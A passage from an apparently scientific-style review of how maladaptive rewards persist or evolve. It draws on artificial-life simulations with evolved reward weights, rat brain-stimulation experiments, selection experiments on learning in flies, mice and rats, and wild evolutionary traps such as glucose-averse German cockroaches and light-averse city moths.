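If disliking poison had raised fitness by several per cent, selection should have had enough time and enough mutants to spread the dislike. In the one-copy model, 350 generations are enough to reduce a harmful variant from 99 to 1 per cent if it lowers its carriers' fitness by about 2.6 per cent. At baseline death rates, a run includes more than 200,000 births, and about one birth in 470 would turn a poison weight of 3 into a negative weight, which is a dislike of poison.

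The advantage may have been small because agents learned slowly. At baseline rates, an average agent eats about six items in its life, and its network gets about six updates. In the poison world, only one or two of those items would be poison, which is hardly enough to learn from. Slow learning would then weaken selection on the poison weight.

But the average includes many agents that died young without children. With 300 to 400 generations in 10 million steps, the typical parent in a surviving lineage was about 30,000 steps old when it had the child that continued the line. By then its network had been updated about 30 times, so at least some parents had probably learned to treat poison differently from empty space.

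The larger reward for normal food would have limited the harm, since an agent that sees both kinds will usually go for the normal food. But agents that learned well would still have been harmed. Suppose an agent has a weight of 8 for food and 2 for poison, and finds one item of food every 1,000 steps. Food then brings it an average reward of 0.008 per step, so it gains reward by going up to 250 steps out of its way for poison, and a good learner would do so.

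Drift could then have determined whether the weight was positive or negative. In a population of 140, drift outweighs selection against a fault that lowers fitness by less than about 0.4 per cent. The threshold would be somewhat higher here because so few agents became parents. A 20 per cent loss of energy would still far exceed the threshold if it reduced survival and breeding correspondingly. Drift therefore explains the result only if the weight had little effect on what agents ate.

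If the effect was that small, chance is enough to explain the positive weights. Agents in the same run are closely related, so each run is roughly one coin toss. The chance that at least four of five runs end up positive is 19 per cent, and the chance that at least three do is 50 per cent. The results for poor food support this reading, because the weights were just as scattered even though selection should have favoured a positive weight.

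The reward for poison may also have helped agents learn. A newborn rewarded for eating any of the 160 items gets a third more early successes than one rewarded only for eating the 120 normal ones. These successes might teach it to move forward and steer towards objects. However, agents sense poison and normal food separately, so learning to approach one may not help them much in approaching the other.

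Weak selection and drift together seem the best explanation, although a small benefit to learning could have contributed. Kanagawa and Doya similarly conclude that one main reward is stable while less important ones can vary widely. Their result doesn't show that a seriously harmful reward can survive selection, because nobody has measured whether agents rewarded for eating poison left fewer descendants than agents that weren't.

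### Attraction to predators and pitfalls

An attraction to danger can also be useful. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators to the simulation. Prey and predators inherited reward weights for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. The reward for seeing another agent grew as that agent came closer, so a negative weight for predators worked like fear. Predators ate any prey that touched their mouths and took 60 per cent of its energy.

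Most prey evolved a fear of predators, but some evolved an attraction to them together with a strong reward for seeing other prey, which made these prey form groups. Both types appeared in all five runs, and attracted prey outnumbered frightened prey in two of them.

The prey's attraction to predators may have been a good strategy. In an earlier version of the study, Kanagawa and Doya compared the prey's weights with the number of children they left. Prey tended to have the most children if their weight for seeing predators was either strongly negative or around 6, and fewer if it was in between. Those with positive weights followed predators from behind, where predators have no sensors. Prey attracted to other prey were also less likely to be eaten. These are correlations, and related prey share several weights, so the attraction itself may not have caused the extra children.

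Different reward functions could coexist for a long time before one replaced the others. Kanagawa and Doya traced one lineage with a strong liking for company and little fear, which lived alongside a more fearful lineage that eventually replaced it. If the simulation had stopped earlier, the survival of the less fearful lineage would have looked like evidence that selection tolerates a lack of fear.

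The predators' hunting ability also affected which rewards evolved. Kanagawa and Doya varied the width of the predators' mouths, from 40 to 80 degrees in the earlier version. Wider mouths made prey easier to catch, and a larger share of the prey evolved fear. More food supported more predators and fewer prey, but a smaller share of the prey evolved fear.

Some wide-mouthed predators evolved a negative reward for eating. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this restraint keeps the prey from running out. In one run, predators with strong rewards for eating and for seeing prey died out after the prey population crashed. But within a population, selection favours whichever predator leaves more offspring, even if its descendants later starve. A simpler explanation is that wide-mouthed predators eat whatever they bump into, so they hardly need a reward for eating.

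In another test, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that drained 10 units of energy. Two of seven populations died out. In the other five, no fear evolved, and the weight for seeing pitfalls became positive. Uneaten food had built up around the pitfalls, so agents that went there could eat well. Some survived three or four collisions.

Kanagawa and Doya think fear didn't evolve partly because the pitfalls were rarely fatal. However, in the earlier version a pitfall took away 50 units, which often killed an agent at once, and the agents still evolved a positive weight. The food is therefore probably the more important reason.

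Selection explains the pitfall weight more easily than the poison weight, because the pitfall weight had the same sign in every run and the agents had something to gain. The reward function had no separate weight for touching a pitfall, so a single weight had to cover both the nearby food and the danger. An agent rewarded for being near pitfalls but penalised for falling in might have done better than any that evolved, but no mutation in this simulation could produce one.

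### Rewards that change with a mother's experience

In these simulations, only random mutation changed the inherited weights. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) tested a system in which a mother's experience changes the rewards her offspring inherit. The agents eat plants, mate and collect coins. When a mother gives birth, the program compares the reward she has received from each source with the amount she inherited as expected for her age. Her offspring inherits a slightly higher reward for coins if she has received more from them than expected, and a slightly lower one if she has received less.

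Coins were useless, but the agents started with a reward for collecting them. Bailey gradually raised the supply from 10 coins every ten seconds to more than 100. With fixed rewards, all 80 populations died out because the agents spent so much time on coins that they ate and mated too little. Half of these populations could evolve bodily traits such as size and lifespan, and half could keep learning, but neither ability prevented extinction. When mothers could pass on updated rewards and bodily traits stayed fixed, more than 80 per cent of populations survived, and the reward for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.04.

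Bailey then made the coins poisonous. In the weaker version, each coin took 0.5 units of energy from its collector, half of what a newborn starts with, and halved the collector's chance of reproducing. Nine of twelve populations survived, and their reward for the coins fell to about 0.01. In the stronger version, each coin removed 2 units and cut the chance of reproducing by 90 per cent. All twelve populations died out before their rewards could adjust. The supply of the stronger poison also rose faster, so it's unclear which difference killed them.

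In the populations that survived, selection still caused much of the fall in the reward for coins, because mothers that collected many coins had fewer offspring. The updating rule doesn't distinguish harmful rewards from helpful ones, so a mother that collects more coins than expected passes on a higher reward for coins, even if they poison her.

Bailey's populations may have lost their reward for poison because the poison was much more harmful than Kanagawa and Doya's. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, an agent that started with 20 units of energy lost only 0.6 units, or 3 per cent, by eating an item of poison, and the poison had no direct effect on its chance of breeding. Bailey's agents also shared one neural network that they all trained, so newborns didn't have to learn about poison from scratch. The updating rule may also have helped remove the reward, but Bailey didn't run a comparison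 in which rewards changed only by random mutation.

### How to tell a tolerated reward from a favoured one

A direct competition could show whether selection favours the reward for poison or just fails to remove it. A researcher could take an agent from the end of one of Kanagawa and Doya's poison runs and make two versions of its reward function, one with a poison weight of 3 and one with −3. The researcher would then fill the poison world with equal numbers of agents with each version, switch off mutation, and let them learn, breed and die as usual.

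The selection coefficient would be the change in log odds per generation. If agents that disliked poison became more common, the reward for poison would be maladaptive and would have persisted in the original population despite that. If they became rarer, selection would favour the reward. A few contests should start with one version rare, because an advantage can depend on how common each version is.

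The researcher would learn little from a single contest, because chance has a large effect among 140 agents. If disliking poison raises fitness by 2 per cent, the average change over about 30 contests of 20 generations each would be roughly three times its standard error. At the speed Kanagawa and Doya report, these contests would take about 20 hours of computing, as long as two of their original runs. The researcher would need more contests if the effective population size were well below 140.

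Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, built a system that compares evolved rewards. It trains an agent on each reward and scores every agent under every reward. A reward survives only if the agent trained on it scores higher under it than every other agent does, and higher than an agent acting at random. A reward for eating poison could easily pass this test if its agent was good at finding poison. The competition between poison weights would have to be scored by number of descendants instead.

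Changes to the poison world could distinguish between the explanations. If selection was too weak, raising the penalty for eating poison from 0.6 to 6 units should make the weight negative in every run. If drift determined the sign, a population ten times larger should produce more consistent weights at the original penalty. If the reward helps newborns learn, it should stop being useful to agents that start life with a trained network. Researchers should also record how much poison the agents eat, since a positive weight does no harm to an agent that never learns to act on it.

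## Laboratory experiments on animals

The reward for eating poison probably did little harm to the simulated agents that kept it. An artificial reward can be strong enough to kill rats, at least when they are on a restricted feeding schedule. Breeding experiments show that animals' responses to rewards, and their ability to learn from them, can change within a few dozen generations when a researcher chooses which animals breed.

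### Rats that pressed a lever instead of eating

In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds placed a rat in an open field and sent brief pulses of current through an electrode in its brain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last pulse. SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, a series on landmark papers about eating and drinking, adds that Olds could change the rat's favourite spot by switching on the current when the rat was somewhere else.

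In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) then let 15 rats turn on the current by pressing a lever. One rat pressed more than 7,500 times in 12 hours and almost stopped when the experimenters turned the current off. The result shows that the current was rewarding, but not that rats preferred it to food, because the box had no food lever.

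In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats one hour a day to press one lever for food or another for brain stimulation. The rats had no other chance to eat. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger, spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved.

The schedule matters a great deal. If a rat needs 40 minutes to eat a day's food, eating takes up two-thirds of a one-hour session but less than 3 per cent of a full day. In *Continuous Opportunity for Reinforcing Brain Stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) gave rats food, water and stimulation around the clock. The rats pressed for stimulation day after day but still ate and did not starve. So the reward could override hunger when the two competed for the same hour, but it did not stop rats from eating when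 they had all day.

Running can also lead rats to starve themselves. In *Self-starvation of rats living in activity wheels on a restricted feeding schedule* (1967), Routtenberg and Kuznesof fed rats for one hour a day and gave some a running wheel for the rest of the time. The rats with wheels ran more and more, ate less than the rats without wheels, and could run themselves to death.

These deaths provide little evidence about how selection acts on such rewards. Wild rats do not encounter electrodes, so no carriers are exposed to them and the selection coefficient is zero. Wild rats do run, but they rarely have both an exercise wheel and a single fixed mealtime.

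### Breeding for reward

A reward system can evolve only if it varies genetically between animals. Lieblich, Cohen and Beiles (1978) tested for such variation in *Selection for high and low rates of self-stimulation in rats*. They bred rats according to how often the animals pressed a lever for brain stimulation, and obtained one line with high rates and one with low rates.

Mice bred for running provide better evidence on the speed of the response. *Artificial selection for increased wheel-running behavior in house mice* (Swallow, Carter and Garland, 1998) describes an experiment with four selected lines and four control lines, each with ten families. Every mouse had a wheel for six days. In the selected lines, the researchers bred from the male and the female that ran furthest in each family over the last two days. After ten generations, the selected lines ran 75 per cent further per day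 than the controls. The within-family heritability estimated from this response averaged 0.19. In later generations, the selected lines levelled off at two and a half to three times the control distance, although selection continued.

It is less certain that these mice find running more rewarding. They run further mainly because they run faster, and selection also changed their muscles and reduced their body size. In *A brief opportunity to run does not function as a reinforcer for mice selected for high daily wheel-running rates* (Belke and Garland, 2007), control mice learned to press a lever to get 90 seconds in a wheel, but the same short run did not work as a reward for the selected mice. Perhaps the selected mice want long runs. Selection can greatly change a rewarded behaviour without an equally simple change in how rewarding the animals find it.

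The evidence for inherited differences in reward is stronger for alcohol. Starting in the 1970s, researchers at Indiana University bred separate lines of rats for high and low alcohol drinking when food and water were also available. The preferring line came to drink more than 5 grams of pure alcohol per kilogram of body weight a day, and the non-preferring line less than 1 gram. Their intake diverged within ten generations. Preferring rats also press levers for alcohol when other food and drink are freely available, and they drink more saccharin solution than non-preferring rats. This suggests that the breeding changed more than the rats' tolerance of alcohol's taste.

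A single pair of lines can drift apart by chance. Kawecki, Lenski and colleagues, in *Experimental evolution*, stress that the unit of replication in such work is the population, not the animal, so measuring hundreds of rats from two lines doesn't rule out chance. The Indiana researchers later bred two more pairs of lines from a different stock, and both pairs diverged in the expected direction.

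The non-preferring rats are relevant to an argument about why animals remain vulnerable to drugs. Van Staaden and Huber (2019), in *Invertebrate Models of Natural and Drug-Sensitive Reward*, note that roundworms will expose themselves to cocaine and nicotine, and crayfish will dose themselves with amphetamine. Many addictive plant chemicals evolved as defences against insects, and they argue that these chemicals work by disrupting the machinery of learning. If so, a mutation that made an insect less sensitive to them would also reduce its initiative and impair its decisions.

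Van Staaden and Huber's claim is about pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, but they give no measurements of the side effects. Non-preferring rats, which have little interest in alcohol, have bred in the laboratory for dozens of generations, so a weaker response to one drug need not be seriously harmful. But caged rats that are given plenty of food don't need much initiative, and the same rats might do worse if they had to find their own.

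### Flies that learned faster from the same punishment

In the running and drinking experiments, the researchers selected directly for the behaviour. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki instead set up conditions in which fruit flies that learned well would leave more offspring. They first published the experiment in 2002, and Mery's *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003) gives the full account.

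Every generation, 150 flies from each of eight selected populations spent three hours with two foods on which they could lay eggs, one made from orange juice and one from pineapple juice. One food contained quinine, which tastes bitter to flies. After this training, the flies got fresh dishes of both foods without quinine. The researchers bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the food that had not been bitter, between three and six hours after the training ended. They put quinine in the pineapple in odd-numbered generations and in the orange in even-numbered ones, so a fixed preference for either fruit would not help for long. Eight control populations were never exposed to quinine.

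At first, the training had no detectable effect on where the flies later laid their eggs. From about generation 15, the selected flies consistently avoided the food that had been bitter. Mery and Kawecki estimated that by generation 23, better learning gave the selected flies a 15 per cent fitness advantage over control flies under the rules of the experiment.

Further tests separated learning from the strength of the punishment.

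| Test | Selected flies | Control flies |
|---|---|---|
| Training needed before they avoided the food | 45 minutes | 135 to 225 minutes |
| Avoidance three hours after training | still present | gone |
| Avoidance after 315 minutes of training | same as controls | same as selected |

With enough training, both groups avoided the food equally. Mery and Kawecki conclude that quinine was no more punishing to the selected flies, which had become faster learners with longer memories. Selection had improved how the flies learned from their inherited aversion to quinine but had not changed the aversion.

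One likely reason is that the signal had little room for improvement. In the first generation, flies already laid only about 2 per cent of their eggs on food that contained quinine. The signal was also perfectly reliable, because the researchers always discarded the eggs laid on the food that had been bitter. At the dose they used, quinine did not measurably reduce the number of eggs. The experiment therefore shows how selection acts on learning when the inherited punishment is accurate, but not what would have happened if it had been misleading.

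The selected flies' improvement extended beyond fruit and quinine. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, reports that they also became better at avoiding a smell that the researchers had paired with violent shaking. Mery mentions unpublished tests in which they learned better with sugar as a reward. Genes that affect learning can evidently affect many kinds of it, which makes it harder for selection to change the response to one harmful reward alone.

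Another attempt to breed flies that avoided a smell paired with shaking produced no response, according to Kawecki. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* reports a quick response in parasitic wasps. Researchers let females lay eggs in hosts on a yellow or a blue background, and bred only from those that chose the same colour a day later. All four selected lines improved within ten generations.

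### When the cue was unreliable

In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) paired quinine with a colour or with a smell. They varied how reliably each pairing predicted where the flies' eggs would survive, so some of the flies' experience was misleading.

After 40 generations, the flies learned more easily from cues that had been reliable for their ancestors. Where smell had been reliable and colour had not, flies became better at associating smell with the bitter taste of quinine, and worse at associating colour with it.

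In this way, selection can reduce or eliminate a harmful habit in a population while leaving the reward or punishment behind it in place. A fly that ignores misleading pairings can keep its dislike of quinine, which is still useful when a smell reliably predicts quinine. Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, a page from Dunlap's laboratory, reports that the laboratory lost its evolved populations during the pandemic shutdown. Researchers can therefore no longer measure how much these flies disliked quinine.

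### How learning changes the evolution of a preference

In the simulations, learning sometimes shielded inherited faults from selection and sometimes helped useful behaviour become innate. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, looked for both effects in flies.

This time the right food stayed the same in every generation. Some populations had to lay eggs on orange and others on pineapple. Within each group, some populations first tasted the wrong food with quinine, so they could learn to avoid it, while the others had to rely on their inherited preference. The researchers then compared how much the inherited preference had changed.

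Populations selected for orange evolved a weaker inherited preference for it if they could learn than if they could not, whereas those selected for pineapple evolved a stronger one. Kawecki suggests that the flies' initial preference explains the difference. They originally laid about 57 per cent of their eggs on orange, so many of those selected for orange were already inclined to choose it.

Suppose two flies would lay 60 and 70 per cent of their eggs on the right food without learning, and 75 and 80 per cent with learning. Learning shrinks the better fly's relative advantage from about 17 per cent to 7 per cent, which weakens selection on the inherited preference. Now suppose the two flies start at 20 and 30 per cent, and the worse fly hardly ever tries the right food. Learning might raise them to 25 and 45 per cent, which would increase the better fly's advantage from 50 to 80 per cent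 and strengthen selection.

Kawecki presents this as a hypothesis and does not rule out other explanations. If the hypothesis is right, learning should protect a slightly wrong preference from selection but expose a badly wrong one to selection, as long as some animals are close enough to the right choice to discover it.

A preference can also persist because the animals have no chance to act on it. *Drosophila* flies dislike laying eggs on food that contains menthol. In *Choice alters Drosophila oviposition site preference on menthol*, researchers kept a population on such food for at least 52 generations, and the females still found it repellent. The paper suggests that the genes behind this response are very robust, perhaps because menthol can be toxic. Another possibility is that selection on the dislike was weak because the flies had no other food to lay on, unless the dislike made them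 lay fewer eggs.

### What better learning costs

Learning can correct some of the damage from a misleading reward, but flies don't learn as well as they could. The wild flies that founded Mery and Kawecki's populations already carried genes for faster learning. Later experiments by Mery and Kawecki suggest that these genes reduce fitness in other ways, which may explain why selection hasn't made flies better learners.

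Mery put ten eggs from a selected or a control population in a vial with ten eggs from a standard white-eyed strain. With plenty of food, the selected and control larvae did equally well. When food was scarce, control flies made up about 80 per cent of the survivors in their vials, and selected flies only about 55 per cent in theirs. Crosses between the selected populations had the same weakness, so inbreeding was not the cause.

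Flies selected for better learning also aged faster. Females lived 15 per cent shorter lives than controls, and males 10 per cent shorter. Conversely, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies from populations that had evolved long lives learned almost 40 per cent worse when young. Kawecki doubts that the loss of lifespan matters much in nature, where few flies reach old age. Competition among larvae for a rotting fruit is much more likely to matter.

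Using the ability to learn can also reduce the number of eggs a fly lays. In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) retrained flies every day for 24 days, alternating which fruit was made bitter with quinine. From about day 12, the good learners laid progressively fewer eggs than flies from the same lines that had nothing to learn. Poor learners given the same training showed no such reduction, which rules out quinine or general stress as the explanation. They suggest that the good learners either spent energy on learning or became confused by conflicting memories.

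Selection seems to weaken the ability to learn when it stops being useful. The New York Times (2014) reported on an experiment in which Hollis and Kawecki made male flies monogamous, so that they no longer had to compete for mates. After a few dozen generations, the males were worse at learning.

The drawbacks of learning may be smaller in other species. *What are the costs of learning?* compared wasps bred for fast learning with control wasps and found no difference in lifespan, body fat, size or number of eggs. The only sign of a drawback was that learning gradually fell back towards its original level when selection stopped, and fell less when selection was only weakened. *Nematode mind*, a review of learning in roundworms, cautions that a negative link between learning and survival or fertility doesn't necessarily mean that the two compete for the same resources.

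A shorter life doesn't always reduce fitness. *The quick are the dead* cites an experiment in which male roundworms bred for better learning survived less well but fathered more offspring.

### Who decides which animals breed

In artificial selection, a researcher decides how a trait affects fitness. Kawecki, Lenski and colleagues therefore distinguish it from experimental evolution, in which any trait that affects survival or breeding under the chosen conditions can evolve. A rat that drinks 5 grams of alcohol per kilogram a day has high fitness in a programme that breeds from heavy drinkers, but this does not show how many young it would raise if it had to avoid predators or feed a litter while drunk.

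In Mery and Kawecki's experiment, selection could act against the drawbacks of better learning, but only those that mattered under laboratory conditions. They raised each generation from 250 eggs on ample food, so the larvae seldom had to compete. When larvae shared crowded vials with the white-eyed strain, four control larvae survived for every surviving competitor, compared with about 1.2 selected larvae. In a population that grew up in such crowding, a 15 per cent advantage from better learning would probably not have outweighed the lower survival, and the ability might never have spread.

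The speed of these responses is also a poor guide to how fast animals evolve in the wild. Kawecki, Lenski and colleagues warn against applying selection coefficients from the laboratory to wild populations without caveats, and note that researchers often don't publish experiments in which nothing evolved. Laboratory selection can be far stronger than selection in the wild. If a researcher tests five brothers and breeds only from the mouse that runs furthest, he will typically run a little more than one standard deviation further than his family's average. If a wild mouse that ran one standard deviation further had only 1 per cent more offspring, selection would be about a hundred times weaker. With the same heritability, the change that took ten generations in the laboratory would then take roughly a thousand.

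## Wild populations facing misleading rewards

Outside the laboratory, a useful reward usually becomes harmful because the animals' environment changes. People have caused many such changes by accident, and pest controllers caused one on purpose when they mixed insecticide with sugar. Some animal populations evolved a different response within a few decades, while others died out or still respond in the harmful way.

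### How an evolutionary trap works

A mouse judges a nest site by cues such as smell and cover, which can become misleading when people alter the landscape. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) describes an animal as trapped if a sudden change in its environment causes a once-reliable cue to lead it to a poor option when a better one is available. Without a better option, a different preference wouldn't help.

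In *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps*, Robertson, Rehage and Sih (2013) explain that a trap can form when a poor option becomes more attractive, when an attractive option becomes worse without looking any different, or when both happen. The trap is severe if animals prefer the worse option and milder if they like the two options equally.

Suppose mice that nest in hedges leave 1.2 successors each, while those that nest on a newly mown verge leave 0.6. If four in five mice choose the verge, the average is 0.72, and the population shrinks by 28 per cent per generation. Suppose also that one mouse in 100 inherits a preference that always leads it to a hedge. In the one-copy model, a population of 10,000 falls to about 990 in ten generations and then starts to grow. A population of 500 would fall to about 50, and a bad winter could then wipe it out.

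Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, modelled networks of linked populations and found that traps did the most damage when they made up a large share of the habitat, greatly reduced fitness and were very attractive.

### Stimuli stronger than any in nature

An animal can also make a mistake because a stimulus is stronger than any its ancestors met. The biologist Niko Tinbergen studied these supernormal stimuli in birds. An oystercatcher, for example, will try to sit on a giant model egg instead of its own. A preference for larger eggs does little harm when all the eggs a bird finds are of natural size. Selection never acted on how oystercatchers respond to giant eggs because their ancestors never encountered them.

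*Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes a similar mistake by male jewel beetles in Western Australia, which tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base that resembled the surface of a female's wing covers. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, and two of them attracted males within half an hour. They saw six males on bottles in all, and the beetles stayed until someone removed them. These few observations show that males make the mistake, but not how many fewer offspring they have as a result.

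*Comparative cognition for conservationists* attributes such errors to miscategorisation, in which an animal treats a new object as a familiar one because the two look alike. Turtles and seabirds that swallow plastic may be making the same kind of error. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* reports that some aquatic insects lay their eggs on roads and buildings that reflect polarised light more strongly than streams do, and that the eggs die.

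### Rewards and fixed responses

Many of the best-known traps don't depend on reward learning. A male beetle doesn't need experience with bottles to be attracted to one. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, found that moths and other flying insects circle lamps because they tilt their backs towards the light, which steers them around it.

| Animal | Misleading stimulus | How the animal comes to respond |
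|---|---|---|
| German cockroach | Sugar in poisoned bait | Inherited reward, which also teaches it to seek certain smells |
| Spindle ermine moth | Electric light | Fixed flight response |
| Jewel beetle | Beer bottle | Fixed mating response |
| Black snake | Toxic toad | Prey preference, apparently inherited |
| Checkerspot butterfly | Introduced plant | Inherited preference for where to lay eggs |
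| Cuckoo host | Cuckoo chick | Feeds whatever chick is in its nest |

Selection can act on any inherited response, so the same population genetics applies to all of them. But an animal can learn to avoid a trap only if it survives the first mistake, can tell that something went wrong and gets another chance. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that some traps offer only one opportunity in a lifetime.

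Experience can also weaken a trap over generations. *Trapped by habitat choice* compares genetically fixed habitat preferences with preferences that animals acquire for the habitat they grew up in. A fixed preference can keep a population in a trap for a long time. If preferences are acquired, a few animals that settle in the better habitat by accident will raise young that prefer it.

### Cockroaches that taste glucose as bitter

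German cockroaches live only in and around buildings and eat almost anything. In the mid-1980s, pest controllers began using commercial baits that combined an insecticide with sugars such as glucose and fructose. The cockroaches' attraction to the sweet taste of glucose, which had helped them find food, now led them to eat the insecticide.

In 1989, researchers in Florida collected cockroaches that refused insecticide bait. *Changes in the Peripheral Chemosensory System Drive Adaptive Shifts in Food Preferences* (Wada-Katsumata, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reports that these cockroaches broke down the insecticide no better than others did, but rejected glucose.

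Glucose acts as a reward in ordinary cockroaches' learning. In *Olfactory Learning Supports an Adaptive Sugar-Aversion Gustatory Phenotype in the German Cockroach*, Wada-Katsumata and Schal (2021) let males drink from tubes placed beside a smell of vanilla or chocolate. Ordinary males learned to prefer a smell paired with glucose, while glucose-averse males learned to avoid that smell. Fructose acted as a reward for both kinds and caffeine as a punishment. After three one-hour sessions, the males remembered what they had learned for at least three days. The averse males could still learn, but their reward function gave glucose a negative value.

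Breeding experiments showed that the aversion was genetic. When researchers crossed a pure averse strain of cockroaches with an ordinary one, all the offspring avoided glucose. When those offspring bred with each other, three-quarters of their young avoided it and the rest accepted it. This ratio is expected if one copy of a single gene variant is enough to cause the aversion, but not if the aversion is learned. Cockroaches with two copies are about ten times as sensitive to glucose as those with one.

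*Changes in Taste Neurons Support the Emergence of an Adaptive Behavior* (Wada-Katsumata, Silverman and Schal, 2013) traced glucose aversion in cockroaches to taste hairs on the mouthparts. In ordinary cockroaches, sugars activate one of the four neurons in each hair, which makes the insect feed, and bitter substances such as caffeine activate another, which makes it stop. In averse cockroaches, glucose also activates the bitter neuron, and this suppresses the sugar neuron's response. Averse cockroaches respond to fructose and caffeine as ordinary ones do.

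Nobody has yet identified the mutation. It may have altered a receptor on the bitter neuron or caused that neuron to make a sugar receptor. Wada-Katsumata and colleagues tentatively favour the first explanation, because the bitter neuron also responds to glucose-like compounds that the ordinary sugar neuron doesn't detect. In either case, a change in the taste system reversed the reward for one sugar without disturbing the rewards for others.

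The same team tested 19 populations, most of them collected in 2009 and 2010 in Puerto Rico, Russia and North Carolina. Seven contained averse cockroaches. Wada-Katsumata and Schal (2024), in *Glucose aversion*, report that the proportion of averse cockroaches in these seven ranged from 0.5 per cent in a Moscow population to 30 per cent in one from Puerto Rico. The researchers recorded from the taste neurons of cockroaches from two wild populations and found the same change in both.

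Such a variant can spread quickly. The laboratory's averse strain went through about 150 generations between 1989 and 2020, roughly five a year. If bait kills half of the glucose-eaters before they breed, and one copy of the variant protects fully, the share of averse cockroaches doubles each generation while they are rare. Within ten generations, or about two years, it would rise from one in 10,000 to nearly one in ten.

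Nobody knows where the variant came from, but it may have existed long before the baits. Some plant toxins contain glucose, and an aversion to it might once have protected the cockroaches' ancestors. If so, the aversion could spread without a new mutation, which would help explain why it appeared in so many places.

Manufacturers replaced the glucose in their baits with other sugars, but this didn't entirely solve the problem. Cockroach saliva breaks down sucrose and maltose into glucose, so a glucose-averse cockroach starts to eat but soon stops. It may also avoid a new bait that smells like an old one.

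### What the aversion costs

Without poison, the aversion to glucose is a disadvantage. Jensen, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues (2017), in *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes*, set up 48 caged populations, each with ten averse and ten ordinary cockroaches, and fed each population one of four diets. If the two kinds were equally fit, a quarter of the later generations should have had two ordinary copies of the gene and accepted glucose. The share was above a quarter after six months where all the food contained added glucose, and after twelve months on every diet, including those without added glucose.

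The sweet taste of glucose therefore comes close to meeting this report's full test for a maladaptive reward mechanism. It has a known heritable alternative, and changes in that alternative's frequency over generations reflect how many descendants its carriers leave. The ordinary reward is maladaptive where glucose baits are in use, and the aversion is maladaptive where they aren't.

The size of the disadvantage is less certain, because the two strains differed in more than one gene. The ordinary strain had lived in laboratories since 1947, while the averse one came from the 1989 collection and regularly received poisoned bait. For *Rapid evolution of an adaptive taste polymorphism disrupts courtship behavior*, Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and colleagues (2022) interbred the strains for several generations to mix their other genes, then separated averse from accepting lines again. On ordinary rodent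 food, the two new lines developed and survived about equally well. The only significant difference was that averse females mated less often.

The reason lies in how these cockroaches court. The male raises his wings and offers a sugary secretion from glands on his back. The female climbs on to eat it, and he needs several seconds to grasp her genitalia. The secretion contains maltose, and when the researchers mixed maltose with a female's saliva, the amount of glucose doubled within five seconds. An averse female therefore starts eating, but the secretion soon tastes bitter to her. In successful courtships with ordinary males, a single bout of feeding lasted about six or seven seconds for ordinary females and less than four for averse females.

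When the researchers put one male and one female together for 24 hours, about half of the averse females mated with ordinary males, compared with more than 70 per cent of ordinary females. Adding fructose to the males' secretion made averse females feed for longer and mate more often, which is good evidence that taste causes their lower mating rate.

The disadvantage probably shrinks as the aversion spreads, because averse females mate more readily with averse males. In another test by Jensen and colleagues, each female spent a night with one averse male and one ordinary male, and 80 per cent of females of each kind produced young. A rare averse female in a building of mostly ordinary males would do worse.

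Averse males have also changed. In *Gustatory polymorphism mediates a new adaptive courtship strategy*, Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and Schal (2023) found that these males begin copulating sooner with averse females and produce more maltotriose, a sugar that saliva breaks down more slowly. These traits are not genetically linked to the aversion. Like the patches in Ely's model, they compensate for a side effect without removing its cause. But ordinary females also respond readily to the new secretion, so it probably wouldn't prevent a population from evolving back to a taste for glucose.

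### City moths and black snakes

Moths that fly to lamps waste time they need for mating and expose themselves to predators. Altermatt and Ebert (2016), in *Reduced flight-to-light behaviour of moth populations exposed to long-term artificial light at night*, tested whether city moths had evolved a weaker response to light. They collected young spindle ermine caterpillars from five brightly lit and six dark areas in Switzerland and France, and raised them under the same conditions. They released the adults at one end of a large cage with a light trap at the other, and counted the captured moths eight hours later. Moths from lit areas had a 30 per cent weaker response to light than moths from dark areas.

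Raising the moths together rules out differences in adult experience, but not effects of the mother or of a caterpillar's first days in the wild. Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024) say in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths* that researchers would need to raise two generations in the laboratory to separate these effects from genetic ones.

The city moths may also have become weaker fliers instead of losing their response to light. Van de Schoot and colleagues measured 680 moths from the original experiment. City males had wings about 4 per cent smaller in area, and females with smaller wings were less likely to reach the lamp. Moths that move around less may do better in cities simply because their food plants grow in scattered patches. In that case, city moths could still be as attracted to light as before, much as flies that learn to ignore an unreliable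 cue can still dislike quinine.

Black snakes in Australia faced a deadlier stimulus, the toxic cane toad, which people introduced in 1935. A snake that eats a large one can die. In *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, Phillips and Shine (2006) found that snakes from areas with toads were less willing to eat them and more resistant to their poison than snakes from areas without toads. These changes took fewer than 23 snake generations. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* notes that the snakes have also become less able to swallow a toad big enough to kill them.

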